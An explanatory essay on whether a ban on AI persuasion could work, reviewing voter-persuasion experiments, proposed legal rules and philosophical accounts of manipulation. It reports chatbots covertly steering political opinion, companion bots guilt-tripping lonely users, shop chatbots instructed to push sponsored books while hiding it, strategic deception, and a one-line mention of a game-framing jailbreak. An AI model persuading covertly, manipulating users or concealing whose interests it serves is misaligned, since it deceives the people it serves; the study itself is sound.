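# The feasibility of banning AI persuasion

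## What would a ban on AI persuasion be, and who has asked for one?

AI persuasion is any process by which an artificial intelligence system changes what people believe or do, whether or not anyone intended the change. A chatbot that convinces a voter to support a candidate is one example, and software that lists one brand of kettle first on a shopping page may be another. Since at least 2021, researchers and lawyers have discussed banning some or all AI persuasion, either permanently or until people understand it better.

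Burtell and Woodside (2023) deliberately left intent out of the definition in *Artificial Influence*. One of their examples is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was checking in 2022 whether LaMDA, the company's conversational language model, used discriminatory language. After many conversations with LaMDA, Lemoine decided that it was sentient and went public. Google did not want LaMDA to convince anyone of this.

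Manipulation, a narrower term than persuasion, is influence that bypasses a person's judgement, as when a companion chatbot tells a lonely user how hurt it will be if she logs off. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) contrasts it with rational persuasion, which offers reasons and evidence that the listener can examine and reject. The paper treats deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, as a special case of manipulation. For example, a sales bot might assure a buyer that a car has never crashed when the records show that it has. Researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on risks from general-purpose AI.

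A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what each user sees, usually to increase a metric such as clicks or time spent. One example is the software that ranks posts on Facebook.

A ban is a prohibition with no end date, such as a statute that forbids political campaigns from ever using persuasive chatbots. A moratorium lasts for a set time or until some condition holds, so the same statute would be a moratorium if it expired after two elections. Restricted access leaves a system in use but lets only approved governments, companies or users run it. Some AI developers already offer certain products for cybersecurity and biological research only to vetted organisations.

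### Why people worry

Persuasion became an industry without AI. Advertisers spent more than $700 billion in 2021, by Burtell and Woodside's figure, but they could not buy personal attention in bulk. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes (2021) argued that the scarce resource is time for one-to-one conversation, and that friends and partners probably shape people's views far more than existing campaigns do. Chatbots can supply that time. Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that Microsoft first built in Asia, had 660 million users between 2014 and 2020. An in-house study cited by Burtell and Woodside found that its conversations averaged 23 turns, against nine for text conversations between humans. Burtell and Woodside imagine such a companion asking its user about last night's election debate and then steering the conversation towards doubts about one candidate.

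Whoever controls a chatbot would decide which views it steers people toward. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) treats the episode as a crude example of what a company could do quietly to millions of people.

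Developers might also build persuasive systems without trying to. Barnes expected that companies training on raw customer feedback would tend to get systems that tell people what they want to hear. In Barnes's worst case, highly persuasive AI would spread ideologies to new adherents almost unchanged, and society would split into isolated camps or settle into stable authoritarianism. Still, Barnes thought this threat was perhaps a tenth as large as the more standard one, that developers fail to make powerful AI pursue the goals they intend.

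### What one conversation does to a voter

In December 2025, Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues published experiments in *Nature* on whether chatbots can sway voters. Nature Asia's press release on the study, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), describes the method. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans stated how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The researchers then randomly paired each person with a chatbot that argued for one of the two candidates. They instructed the chatbot to be positive, respectful and fact-based, and to acknowledge the person's views while making a compelling case. Each participant exchanged three rounds of messages with it. The team ran similar experiments around the 2025 national elections in Canada, with 1,530 people and chatbots for Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland, with 2,118 people and chatbots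 for Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki.

In the American experiment, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards Trump. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the larger shift was roughly four times the effect of traditional advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. People who already favoured the chatbot's candidate became only slightly firmer in their support. These figures are average shifts along a scale, not the share of voters who switched. The senior author, David Rand, said that about one in 10 participants in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the United States, reported changing their voting intention, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots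 Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*.

The chatbots persuaded people mostly by offering facts. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary published alongside the study, reports that the researchers coded 27 rhetorical strategies and found that offering factual information was one of the strongest predictors of success, well ahead of emotional appeals. When the researchers stopped the model from using facts, it became much less persuasive. Some of the information was false, and chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. These findings are a problem for a ban aimed only at sinister kinds of influence, because one of the most effective strategies looked like ordinary argument.

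The participants had signed up to talk to the AI and knew that it would try to persuade them, whereas a voter at home can close the chat window.

### How far the evidence reaches

In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded from laboratory evidence that AI systems are often at least as good as non-expert humans at changing people's minds, which is consistent with Lin and colleagues' results. It found little systematic evidence that manipulation by AI is widespread or especially effective outside the laboratory. Only about 1% of the content that social media users or platforms flag as misleading counts as AI-generated, and AI companies that investigated influence operations run with their systems found little sign that people shared the output widely. Getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it. According to the report, labelling content as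 AI-generated has not reduced its manipulative effect, and measures against manipulation would probably also curtail educational, emotional and commercial uses of AI.

Its comparison with non-experts was out of date within months. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash prizes, but the AI still shifted opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. It outperformed even specially coached debaters unless the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length, so its advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver in a short time. These results concern text and may not carry over to conversations in person.

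Some of the persuasive effect can last a month or more. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the American effect in Lin and colleagues' study remained after a month, while News Central TV gives about half for the parallel British research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists an experiment with 2,190 people in which talking to an AI lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points, and the effect was still present two months later. It adds that researchers need to do more work on how long effects last under realistic conditions. Durability matters little for a campaign that reaches people in the last week before a vote.

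Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions, using their own names and email addresses. Conversation with the AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But how much a version of the AI changed attitudes was almost unrelated to how much it increased signing, with a correlation of 0.05 across 15 experimental conditions. Adding more information to the conversation helped change attitudes but did not further increase signing, and the gains in signing came mainly from people who already supported the cause. Studies of attitudes, including Lin and colleagues' study, are therefore a poor guide to which systems will get people to act. Signing a petition also takes little effort, and the results may not extend to decisions that demand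 more of people.

Barnes doubted that people would easily change important actions after a short exchange with an AI they do not trust, because humans evolved among other humans who wanted to manipulate them. Barnes worried more about AI companions and assistants that people use for months, and imagined one with about as much influence on its user's opinions as a charismatic, opinionated spouse.

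The field experiment by Velez and colleagues is evidence against both parts of this. They gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose assistant to use for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of change relative to the normal spread of views. One openly persuasive conversation at the end moved another group by 0.36, about ten times as much. When opinion was measured simply as support or no support, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

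So short contact can change stated opinions a good deal, whatever its effect on important actions. A familiar assistant barely changed them, but this is weaker evidence against Barnes than it looks. The assistant raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, four in ten participants never encountered the subject, and the relevant sentences came to a median of 54 words per conversation. Participants also didn't have months to form an attachment. The experiment shows that a company would struggle to slip one political message into everyday use unnoticed (participants rated the altered assistant as more biased), but it shows little about what a beloved companion could do.

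### What people have proposed to forbid

The broadest proposal would ban all AI persuasion. Burtell and Woodside examine prohibition as one of four responses, along with identifying AI agents, building truthful AI and legal remedies. They do not advocate a ban, and they conclude that none of the four responses would be fully effective.

Barnes listed several points at which society could intervene:

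1. Keep highly persuasive AI from becoming common, by not building systems that are too good at persuasion or by limiting the time people spend with AI.
2. Learn to tell systems that manipulate from systems that usefully inform, then ban the manipulative ones or attach disclaimers to them.
3. Build AI that can sort manipulative from informative content at scale, and let individuals filter what they read with it.
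4. Give people other defences, such as ways to verify that they are talking to a human, or training in critical thinking.

A ban could fit into this list in two places, with different requirements. A ban on building very persuasive systems would require a way to measure persuasive skill, and it would block honest systems along with dishonest ones. A ban on manipulative systems would spare the honest ones, but someone would have to draw the line between manipulation and honest persuasion, which researchers still dispute. Barnes also suggested that developers prohibit persuasive or manipulative uses of their products, which would not require legislation.

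Other proposals cover a single setting. In *AI's Ability to Manipulate Decision Making Requires a Moratorium on Its Use*, the law professor Jennifer Bard (2023) asked the United States to forbid the use of persuasive AI to obtain consent for research on human subjects. Bard calls this a ban, but it would last "until more is known" about how to reduce the threat, which makes it a moratorium. The argument starts from existing US research regulations, which grew out of the scandal over the Tuskegee syphilis study. They give people a right to decide whether to take part without undue influence, and people cannot waive that protection. Ethics boards must approve in advance everything a study shows to potential participants. Software that adapts its pitch to each person leaves a board with no fixed text to approve, and an avatar could take on the voice and face of the person a candidate trusts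 most. Drug companies also have strong commercial reasons to fill their trials quickly.

Bard wanted the executive branch to act at once, and thought researchers could also adopt the rule on their own. The proposal benefits from a setting that has a gatekeeper and an established idea of improper influence, which most conversations with a chatbot lack. But Bard called the general moratorium on AI innovation that people in the industry were then requesting "probably impossible to accomplish".

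A ban could also apply to elections. Vargiu and Nai expect that future campaign rules will need to limit political outreach by AI and require disclosure when a voter is talking to a machine, along with openness about what developers trained the system to do. Velez and colleagues, writing in November 2026, point instead to independent audits. An auditor who gives a chatbot the same prompts over time could notice when its answers become political.

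The European Union's AI Act forbids AI practices that use "subliminal techniques" or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The proposal that Bard quotes named age and disability among those vulnerabilities, so it was plainly meant to protect children, among others. The World Health Organization supported the prohibition. A New York law forbids specific chatbot behaviours.

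Rules about persuasion techniques are based on the assumption that the techniques cause the harm, and the evidence for this is mixed. Akbulut and colleagues tested a Google model with a hidden persuasive goal on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, when it was instructed to use them, and 8.8% did when it was not. Both versions were more persuasive than static information cards on most measures, and they did not differ significantly from each other. In the investment task, however, the manipulative version strengthened existing beliefs in more people, so the effect of manipulative techniques may depend on the subject.

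Burtell and Woodside object that almost anything can persuade, even a ranked feed or a picture. Can lawmakers still write a rule that stops the AI persuasion people fear without also covering much of ordinary AI or leaving easy loopholes? Would it have fewer drawbacks to restrict powerful systems to governments or companies that people think are responsible?

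## Why might such a ban take in much of AI?

Burtell and Woodside set out their objection to a ban in a single paragraph. They grant that a successful ban would prevent all the harms they worry about, then argue that it would probably come at a high cost. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Nearly anything might persuade somebody of something.
2. Persuasion need not be verbal. A recommender system can persuade through the order in which it lists things.
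3. As AI models become more general, they may gain more nonverbal ways to influence people.
4. So a ban on AI persuasion would almost certainly have to forbid a large share of AI, or else risk leaving many loopholes.

According to this argument, any ban on AI persuasion will be either badly over-inclusive, forbidding things it was not meant to stop, or badly under-inclusive, allowing things it was meant to stop.

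Their example of nonverbal persuasion is a restaurant. The Thai government supports Thai restaurants around the world, hoping to improve people's opinion of Thailand. If an AI agent managed one of these restaurants, it would be part of a persuasion campaign, but an inspector who read everything it wrote would find only routine business such as food orders and staff schedules. To stop the campaign, a law would have to cover software that only manages a restaurant.

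This was a thought experiment in 2023, when Burtell and Woodside noted that AI models could not yet open restaurants. AI agents now manage cafés. In April 2026 the start-up Andon Labs opened one in Stockholm run by an agent nicknamed Mona, which uses Google's Gemini model. Mona handles everything from hiring to inventory, while humans make and serve the coffee (Daily Sabah, *Meet Mona*, 2026). When an Andon café needed a barista, the agent in charge advertised the job, screened applicants, interviewed them by phone and made the offers (Fortune, 2026). The Stockholm café was struggling to make a profit in its first weeks, but a government that wanted to improve its image abroad might accept that.

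### How much depends on the definition

Burtell and Woodside count a change in users' beliefs as AI persuasion even if nobody intended it. They have good reasons for this, since it is hard to know whether an AI system intends anything, and requiring intent would exclude cases like Blake Lemoine's. But if persuasion doesn't require intent, it is almost trivially true that nearly anything can persuade. Even a weather app that leads people to expect rain, or a thermostat that leads its owner to believe the room is at 19 degrees, would count as persuasion.

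The Thai restaurants are an odd example of unplanned influence, because the Thai government does have an aim. They show that persuasion doesn't need words, but not that a ban must cover influence nobody planned. A law against using AI businesses to promote a government's image would apply to the sponsored restaurant but not to an ordinary pizzeria. Investigators would have to prove the purpose from funding records, since the two restaurants would operate in much the same way.

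The argument also relies on a very low threshold for persuasion. Burtell and Woodside write that nearly anything "might possibly" persuade a human of something. Lawmakers don't usually ban things, such as kitchen knives, because of what they might possibly do. They can consider whether an effect is likely, how large it is and whether it does harm. A ban that used Burtell and Woodside's definition would therefore cover much of AI, but they wrote that definition to study persuasion, and a legislature could write a different one.

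### Six systems and five rules

One way to test the argument is to draft some rules and try them on particular systems. Take these six:

- a tutor that explains evolution to a doubtful teenager and urges her to finish her homework
- a navigation app that preselects one of three routes
- a spam filter that moves messages to a junk folder, now and then including a candidate's fundraising email
- a news feed that ranks posts to get as many clicks as possible
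- a companion chatbot that talks to a lonely man every evening and tells him how sad it is when he leaves
- a campaign chatbot that argues for a candidate politely, using only accurate facts

People who fear AI persuasion are mostly thinking of systems like the feed, the companion and the campaign chatbot. Hardly anyone wants to ban the tutor, the navigation app or the spam filter. A good rule would therefore forbid the first three, at least in the form described here, and allow the others.

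Lawmakers could draw the line in at least five places:

- Effect: nobody may run an AI system that changes what people believe.
- Intent: nobody may run an AI system in order to change what people believe.
- Technique: nobody may run an AI system that uses manipulative techniques.
- Capability: nobody may run an AI model that persuades people better than some set level in a test conversation.
- Setting: nobody may use AI to persuade voters on behalf of an election campaign.

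In the table, "yes" means the rule would forbid the system. A "yes" in the first three rows means the rule is over-inclusive, and a "no" in the last three means it has a loophole.

| System | Effect | Intent | Technique | Capability | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if it runs on a strong general model | No |
| Navigation app | Yes | Borderline | Disputed | No | No |
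| Spam filter | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| News feed | Yes | No | Disputed | No | No |
| Companion chatbot | Yes | No, unless someone pays to promote a view through it | Disputed | Yes, if it runs on a strong general model | No |
| Campaign chatbot | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

None of the five rules gets all six systems right. They make different mistakes, some much worse than others.

### Effect

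The effect rule is the total ban that Burtell and Woodside had in mind, and it forbids everything in the table. A legislature might try to narrow it to systems that shift beliefs by more than a certain amount. The tutor would probably exceed that limit first, because tutoring is meant to change beliefs.

A threshold on effect size would also get the priorities backwards, because people object to covert political steering for reasons other than how much it shifts opinion. In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, one openly persuasive conversation moved opinion far more than the secretly instructed assistant did, so a threshold between the two effects would forbid the open conversation and allow the covert operation.

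### Intent

Requiring intent cuts the number of clearly forbidden systems from six to two, which shows roughly how much Burtell and Woodside's conclusion depends on their definition. Unfortunately, the tutor is one of the two. The feed and the companion are no longer clearly forbidden, because the companies behind them want clicks and hours of use and may not care what anyone believes.

Lawmakers could extend the rule to behaviour, so that nobody may run an AI system to change what people believe or do. That would cover the feed and the companion, whose owners want people to click and to keep talking. It would also cover an app that reminds patients to take their pills. Many people pay for this kind of pressure. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), a team mostly from Google DeepMind, note in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* that consumers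 widely want persuasive techniques in services such as weight management and educational coaching. An exception for people who agree to be persuaded would protect those services, but it would also protect a campaign chatbot whose users had signed up for an argument, as the participants in Lin and colleagues' election experiments had.

A ban based on intent would also have to specify whose intent counts. If it is the machine's, a court would have to decide whether a language model can intend anything. Jones and Bergen (2024), cognitive scientists who reviewed the research in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, name Burtell and Woodside among the researchers who avoid this problem by leaving mental states out of their definitions. Jones and Bergen think such definitions can miss something valuable. A chatbot that gets a date wrong at random is different from one that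 can give the right answer but gives a false one when someone rewards or instructs it to do so. Jones and Bergen call the second behaviour strategic deception.

Jones and Bergen describe a way to keep the distinction by looking at where the behaviour came from, without looking inside a machine's mind. A model may seem to be trying to persuade because its training text contained examples of persuasion, because developers rewarded it for persuading people, or because someone gave it an instruction such as "persuade X to donate money to charity". Companies could be required to keep records of rewards and instructions, which an investigator could then use. There would be no such records for behaviour that a model picked up from its training text, and LaMDA's effect on Lemoine may be an example of this.

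A law could also punish carelessness. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, last revised March 2026) describes an algorithm that tries out different notifications and layouts and keeps whichever produce more of some target behaviour. The algorithm could easily settle on a design that people would call manipulative if a human had chosen it. One answer in the entry is to hold the designer responsible for not taking enough care to prevent this. That standard would cover a companion chatbot that had learned by trial and error to make its users feel guilty. But a designer can only take care to avoid something specific, so the law would still have to define which kinds of influence are wrong.

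### Technique

El-Sayed and colleagues make the most developed attempt to say this for AI. They distinguish outcome harm, which comes from what a person does after being persuaded, from process harm, which comes from persuasion that bypasses the person's reasoning or exploits a weakness in it. Honest argument can cause outcome harm without process harm. For example, a system might give someone sound reasons to eat better, and the person might then develop an eating disorder. Manipulation causes process harm even when the outcome is good.

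This matters for a ban because outcomes depend so much on the person. A chatbot that persuades its users to count calories may help one reach a healthy weight and endanger another who is already underweight. A rule about process could be the same for everyone, while a rule about outcomes would have to treat the same message differently for these two users. The developer may not know which user is which. El-Sayed and colleagues also think that people agree more that manipulation is wrong than they do about which outcomes are harmful.

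They define manipulative output as output that is likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting cognitive biases or misrepresenting information, in a way that is likely to damage the person's decision-making. They then list six mechanisms through which generative AI persuades:

- building trust and rapport
- seeming human
- personalisation
- deception and lack of transparency
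- manipulative strategies, such as threats, scapegoating and making people doubt their own judgement
- altering the choices in front of someone, for example through defaults or cherry-picked options

The list is meant to help developers find and reduce harm, and it would work badly as a statute. It lists politeness under trust and rapport, and the word "I" under seeming human. Personalisation includes remembering what the user said earlier, which El-Sayed and colleagues consider nearly harmless in itself. An argument for taking a break from work, for example, is better if it takes account of the listener's history of burnout. Defaults, such as the navigation app's preselected route, are everywhere. Only deception and the manipulative strategies look like something a legislature could simply forbid.

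El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and also shames clients about their bodies. Jones and Bergen make the same point about choosing facts to support a case. The campaign chatbot does this by telling voters only true things that favour one candidate. If lawmakers call that manipulation, they have banned advocacy, including the kind that human lawyers do in court. If they don't, the technique rule leaves out one of the most effective strategies in Lin and colleagues' study.

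In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) try to draw the line more sharply by arguing that manipulation is hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally steers someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides, in a way the person couldn't easily notice. On this account, nutrition labels are not manipulative. Putting the healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria is "plausibly manipulative", because it is supposed to work without anyone noticing, although its benefits might justify it. The news feed probably counts as manipulation if its designers exploit their users' weaknesses, and a preselected route might count too.

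Noggle objects in an encyclopedia entry that a lot of manipulation, such as nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, isn't hidden. Susser and colleagues reply that in such cases someone has usually tried and failed to hide the strategy, so strictly speaking these are only attempts at manipulation.

Other philosophers define manipulation as trickery or as pressure that falls short of coercion. In 1996 Noggle defended a version of the trickery view, on which a manipulator tries to give someone a faulty belief, desire or emotion, such as guilt over something that isn't their fault. This view covers guilt trips but has trouble with plain nagging, which doesn't trick anyone. In 2025 Noggle proposed the Mistake Account, which is meant to cover both trickery and pressure. On this account, manipulation works by inducing a mistake, either a faulty state of mind or a choice that goes against the person's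 own better judgement.

These differences would matter in court. Suppose the companion chatbot tells the lonely man that it will be sad if he logs off, and he stays for another hour. On the hidden-influence account, this may not be manipulation, because he can see that the chatbot is asking him to stay, unless the relevant hidden fact is that the company measures its success by the hours people spend with it. On the trickery account, it is manipulation if the software feels nothing, because then his guilt is misplaced. On the Mistake Account, it is also manipulation if he knew he ought to go to bed and gave in anyway.

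Some philosophers think manipulation can't be defined. Shlomo Cohen argues, in a 2025 book that Noggle's entry describes, that it is a loose cluster of features with no clear boundary. He also argues that it isn't typically bad, since people constantly use mild forms of it to put each other at ease. The harm is also disputed. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that only empirical testing can show whether manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy.

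A law against manipulation can be written before philosophers agree on what manipulation is. In *Manipulation*, Cass Sunstein (2025), a Harvard law professor, accepts that no definition captures all manipulation, and still proposes a legal right not to be manipulated. He would limit the right to egregious cases that do real harm, because a broader right runs a serious risk of being vague and covering too much (chapter *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*). He would start with particular practices, such as hidden terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money and time.

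The test cases that open Sunstein's book show why he is so cautious. They include a social media feed that uses AI to maximise engagement and a hotel that advertises rooms at $200 a night but leaves out $90 in compulsory fees. But they also include frightening pictures that a government requires on cigarette packets, and a city that makes clean energy the default unless customers opt out. A ban on fear appeals would cover the cigarette warnings, and a ban on exploiting defaults would cover the energy scheme.

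Sunstein's narrow approach would avoid those results. It would also leave untouched most of the AI persuasion that people fear, since neither the campaign chatbot nor the sad companion involves hidden contract terms. The European Union's prohibition likewise requires both a certain kind of technique and significant harm.

### Capability

Under a capability rule, regulators would test how well a model persuades people and forbid it above a certain score, so they wouldn't have to judge individual conversations. But a model's persuasiveness is tied to its other abilities. In the debating experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the AI's advantage seemed to come from how much information it could deliver in a short time. A model that knows a great deal and explains it clearly will persuade people and also make a good tutor. The rule would cover both uses and anything else that companies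 build on the same model, but not the news feed, because the test wouldn't apply to it.

The same experiment suggests a cruder version of the ban, which would limit the speed and length of chatbots' replies. The AI lost its lead over specially coached debaters when the researchers imposed these limits. Nobody would have to define persuasion, but every chatbot would become slower and terser, including the ones people use to learn chemistry.

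Another approach is to control what a model learns. Martin Skladany (2025), a professor at Penn State Dickinson Law, proposes in *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us* that lawmakers ban research on human weaknesses from training data. Skladany calls such limits "datarails", to distinguish them from the guardrails that developers put on a model's output. The ban would cover neuroscience and behavioural economics, the study of how people's choices depart from perfect rationality. Models could not learn from research on loss aversion, herd behaviour, anchoring or framing effects, or on how time pressure and rewards affect decisions.

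Skladany argues mainly that users can get around guardrails. One hacker got ChatGPT to give bomb-making instructions by telling it he wanted to play a game. Developers can't anticipate every such trick, and slow, subtle manipulation is harder to spot than a bomb recipe. Skladany thinks it is much simpler to check the training data beforehand and remove the dangerous material.

Governments could enforce the rule by requiring companies to document what they excluded and to disclose random samples of their data. Officials could also try to extract forbidden knowledge from models, and pay outside hackers who succeed. Skladany expects developers to object that models can't unlearn what they have already learned, and answers that retraining is expensive but possible. He would consider exceptions for medical and public health research and for specialised educational tools that aren't connected to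 the internet or to other AI programs.

The proposal has an advantage over the other rules because an inspector can check whether a journal article is in a dataset without deciding what manipulation is. But unlike bomb-making instructions, which are a fairly small and distinctive body of text, knowledge of human weakness appears in many kinds of writing. When Sunstein asked ChatGPT for a manipulative opening to his book, the opening it wrote promised the reader forbidden secrets. He points out that the serpent in Genesis used some of the same techniques on Eve. Philosophers' favourite example of a manipulator is Iago, from *Othello*. A developer could delete every paper on behavioural economics and still leave the Bible, Shakespeare and a century of advertising in the training data.

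Models can also learn to persuade from feedback. Jones and Bergen explain that developers can reward a model directly for changing people's minds, or use signals such as click-through rates, and that a model trained this way might find methods no human had thought of. Skladany concedes that AI might infer people's weaknesses from how they talk to each other, and replies that a future possibility is no excuse for doing nothing now. That would be a fair answer if the ban removed most of the danger in the meantime, but he offers no experiment comparing a model trained on this research with one trained without it. The evidence that much of the persuasive effect comes from facts suggests that the difference could be small, since the campaign chatbot needs information about taxes and hospitals rather than the literature on loss aversion.

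The ban would also make some helpful AI less useful. Sunstein is optimistic that AI can help people overcome their biases, for instance by supplying information they lack. An AI financial assistant that had never learned about present bias, the tendency to favour immediate rewards over later ones, would be worse at helping people save.

### Setting

The setting rule's two mistakes in the table are loopholes for the feed and the companion. It is the only one of the five rules that clearly does not cover the tutor, the navigation app and the spam filter. Bard's proposed moratorium on using persuasive AI to recruit research subjects has the same advantage. Lawmakers can also look for settings where somebody already keeps records, as ethics boards do for research. Skladany would like countries to limit AI in politics, in addition to the restrictions on data.

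The weakness is in borderline cases. Burtell and Woodside imagine an AI companion that turns its user against a candidate, but that companion isn't part of a campaign unless a campaign paid for it. A chatbot that teaches civics could also turn its users against a candidate.

Lawmakers could combine two of the five lines, for example by forbidding a system only if someone deployed it to change beliefs and it operates in an election. Adding a condition can only shrink the set of forbidden systems, so it reduces over-inclusion but may open new loopholes. Forbidding any system that meets either condition has the opposite effect. A well-chosen pair of conditions can still do better than either one alone. A ban based on intent alone would cover both the tutor and the campaign chatbot, while a ban that also requires an election setting would cover the chatbot but not the tutor.

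### The comparison with fraud

Burtell and Woodside's argument seems to count equally against bans on fraud and deceptive advertising. People can deceive each other in endless ways, with or without words, and governments ban these practices anyway. The boundaries of those bans are vague. Sunstein gives the example of an airline ticket that costs "just $199" until extra fees bring it to $299. The seller has deceived the buyer without making a false statement, so courts and regulators have to decide, case by case, how prominent such fees should be. Few people would conclude from this that the law against deceptive advertising is useless.

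Burtell and Woodside note that the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces rules against deceptive advertising, does not evaluate "puffery" such as "this is the best product ever". They presume this is because customers recognise it easily. Although the regulator deliberately leaves this large gap, the rest of the law still has value. A ban on some AI persuasion could also be worth passing with gaps like this.

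This is the strongest reply to the argument, and it works for narrow bans, though the comparison with deception makes them look a little easier than they are. An investigator can check for deception by comparing what the buyer believed with the facts, but there is often no similar test for manipulation. Sunstein thinks that a right not to be manipulated is much harder to define than a right not to be deceived. Old exceptions for exaggerated sales talk may also stop making sense because, as Burtell and Woodside point out, people might take "this is the best product ever" much more seriously from a personal assistant that they trust.

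The reply fails for a total ban because the problem is the ban's breadth, which sensible judgement in borderline cases can't fix. Fraud law forbids a small part of persuasion and leaves a wide range of it clearly legal, such as an honest advertisement with the full price in large type. The effect rule, by contrast, plainly forbids the tutor, because the tutor changes beliefs.

A legislature could ban everything and then exempt tutors, navigation apps, spam filters and so on. The list of exemptions would be very long, and campaigns would try to get onto it, perhaps by relaunching their chatbots as tutors for voters. Officials would then have to decide whether a chatbot was teaching or campaigning, a judgment that a total ban was supposed to avoid. A temporary ban would be just as broad, since a two-year moratorium would make AI tutors illegal for two years. Burtell and Woodside suggest restricting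 powerful systems to a few trusted governments or companies as a less absolute option.

So the argument succeeds against a ban on all AI persuasion as Burtell and Woodside define it. It holds even if AI doesn't gain more nonverbal means of influence, since feeds and spam filters already exist. Against narrower bans, it shows only that there will be loopholes, and their number is a poor guide to how much they matter. A rule against manipulative techniques might have a single loophole, for accurate but one-sided argument, that could allow most AI campaigning, while an election rule with a dozen loopholes might still keep persuasive chatbots out of most official campaigns.

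## How do AI systems persuade without arguing?

An AI system can persuade without stating an argument, as in Burtell and Woodside's example of the sponsored restaurant. It can also persuade through the order of a list, a picture, a tone of voice or a preselected option, or by leaving out a fact.

In *Persuasion Tools*, a post marked as speculation, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) made an early attempt to map the variety. He listed six kinds of tool:

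- analysers, which use testing and personal data to design and target messages
- feeders, meaning recommender systems
- chatbots that someone retrains to promote a view
- coaches, which advise a human persuader on what to say to a particular person
- drugs that make people more suggestible
- the "Imperius Curse", an input that makes its target agree to a request or adopt a belief

Kokotajlo doubted that the last of these would work on humans but thought it might work on AI systems, because an attacker could copy one and experiment on it until something worked. He expected most persuasion tools to improve gradually.

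Most of the tools on Kokotajlo's list persuade by finding better words, and only the feeds and the drugs can work without them. The list leaves out AI-drafted emails and the products a shopping assistant chooses to display, both of which are now common. But Kokotajlo also guessed that selective reporting was a much bigger problem than fake news, and recent experiments on shopping partly support that guess.

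### Placement and omission in a bookshop

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) asked 2,012 American eBook readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book afterwards. The shop's software randomly marked one in five displayed books as sponsored, so people who ignored the promotion would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

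Each participant used one of five versions of the shop. The chatbots ran on five leading models, and the results did not differ significantly between models.

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first and described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote the sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
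| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote the sponsored books and hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The researchers measured detection by asking participants whether the shop had favoured any books and, if so, which ones. The score is the average share of the named books that were sponsored, with a zero for anyone who noticed no favouritism.

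Placing sponsored books first had little effect by itself. People using the chatbot that did only this chose sponsored books more often than the 20% expected by chance, but not significantly more often than people using the search page. The larger effect came from instructing the chatbot to persuade.

Concealment reduced the share of sponsored choices by 20.5 points, about half of the unconstrained chatbot's gain over chance. It also roughly halved the detection score. Only 14.6% of people who used the secretive chatbot reported any bias, compared with 22.3% for the unconstrained one. The researchers tested the two versions about two weeks apart, so the comparison is a little weaker than one within a single experiment, but the gap is large.

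Salvi and colleagues predicted that the labels would reduce sponsored choices. These choices fell by 5.7 points, but the drop could easily be chance. The researchers suspect that people took the label as a fact about the book and still treated the chatbot's advice as impartial.

In the transcripts, the chatbots praised nearly every sponsored book in glowing terms, but the two tactics that best predicted a sponsored choice were aimed at the rival books. In the unconstrained version, the chatbots attached caveats and warnings to rivals far more often than to sponsored books, a difference of 55 percentage points. They also gave rivals perfunctory descriptions more often, by 42 points, and wrote on average 67 fewer words about them. The chatbots rarely made things up. A reader who saw only the entry for one of these rivals would find a short, slightly cautious description.

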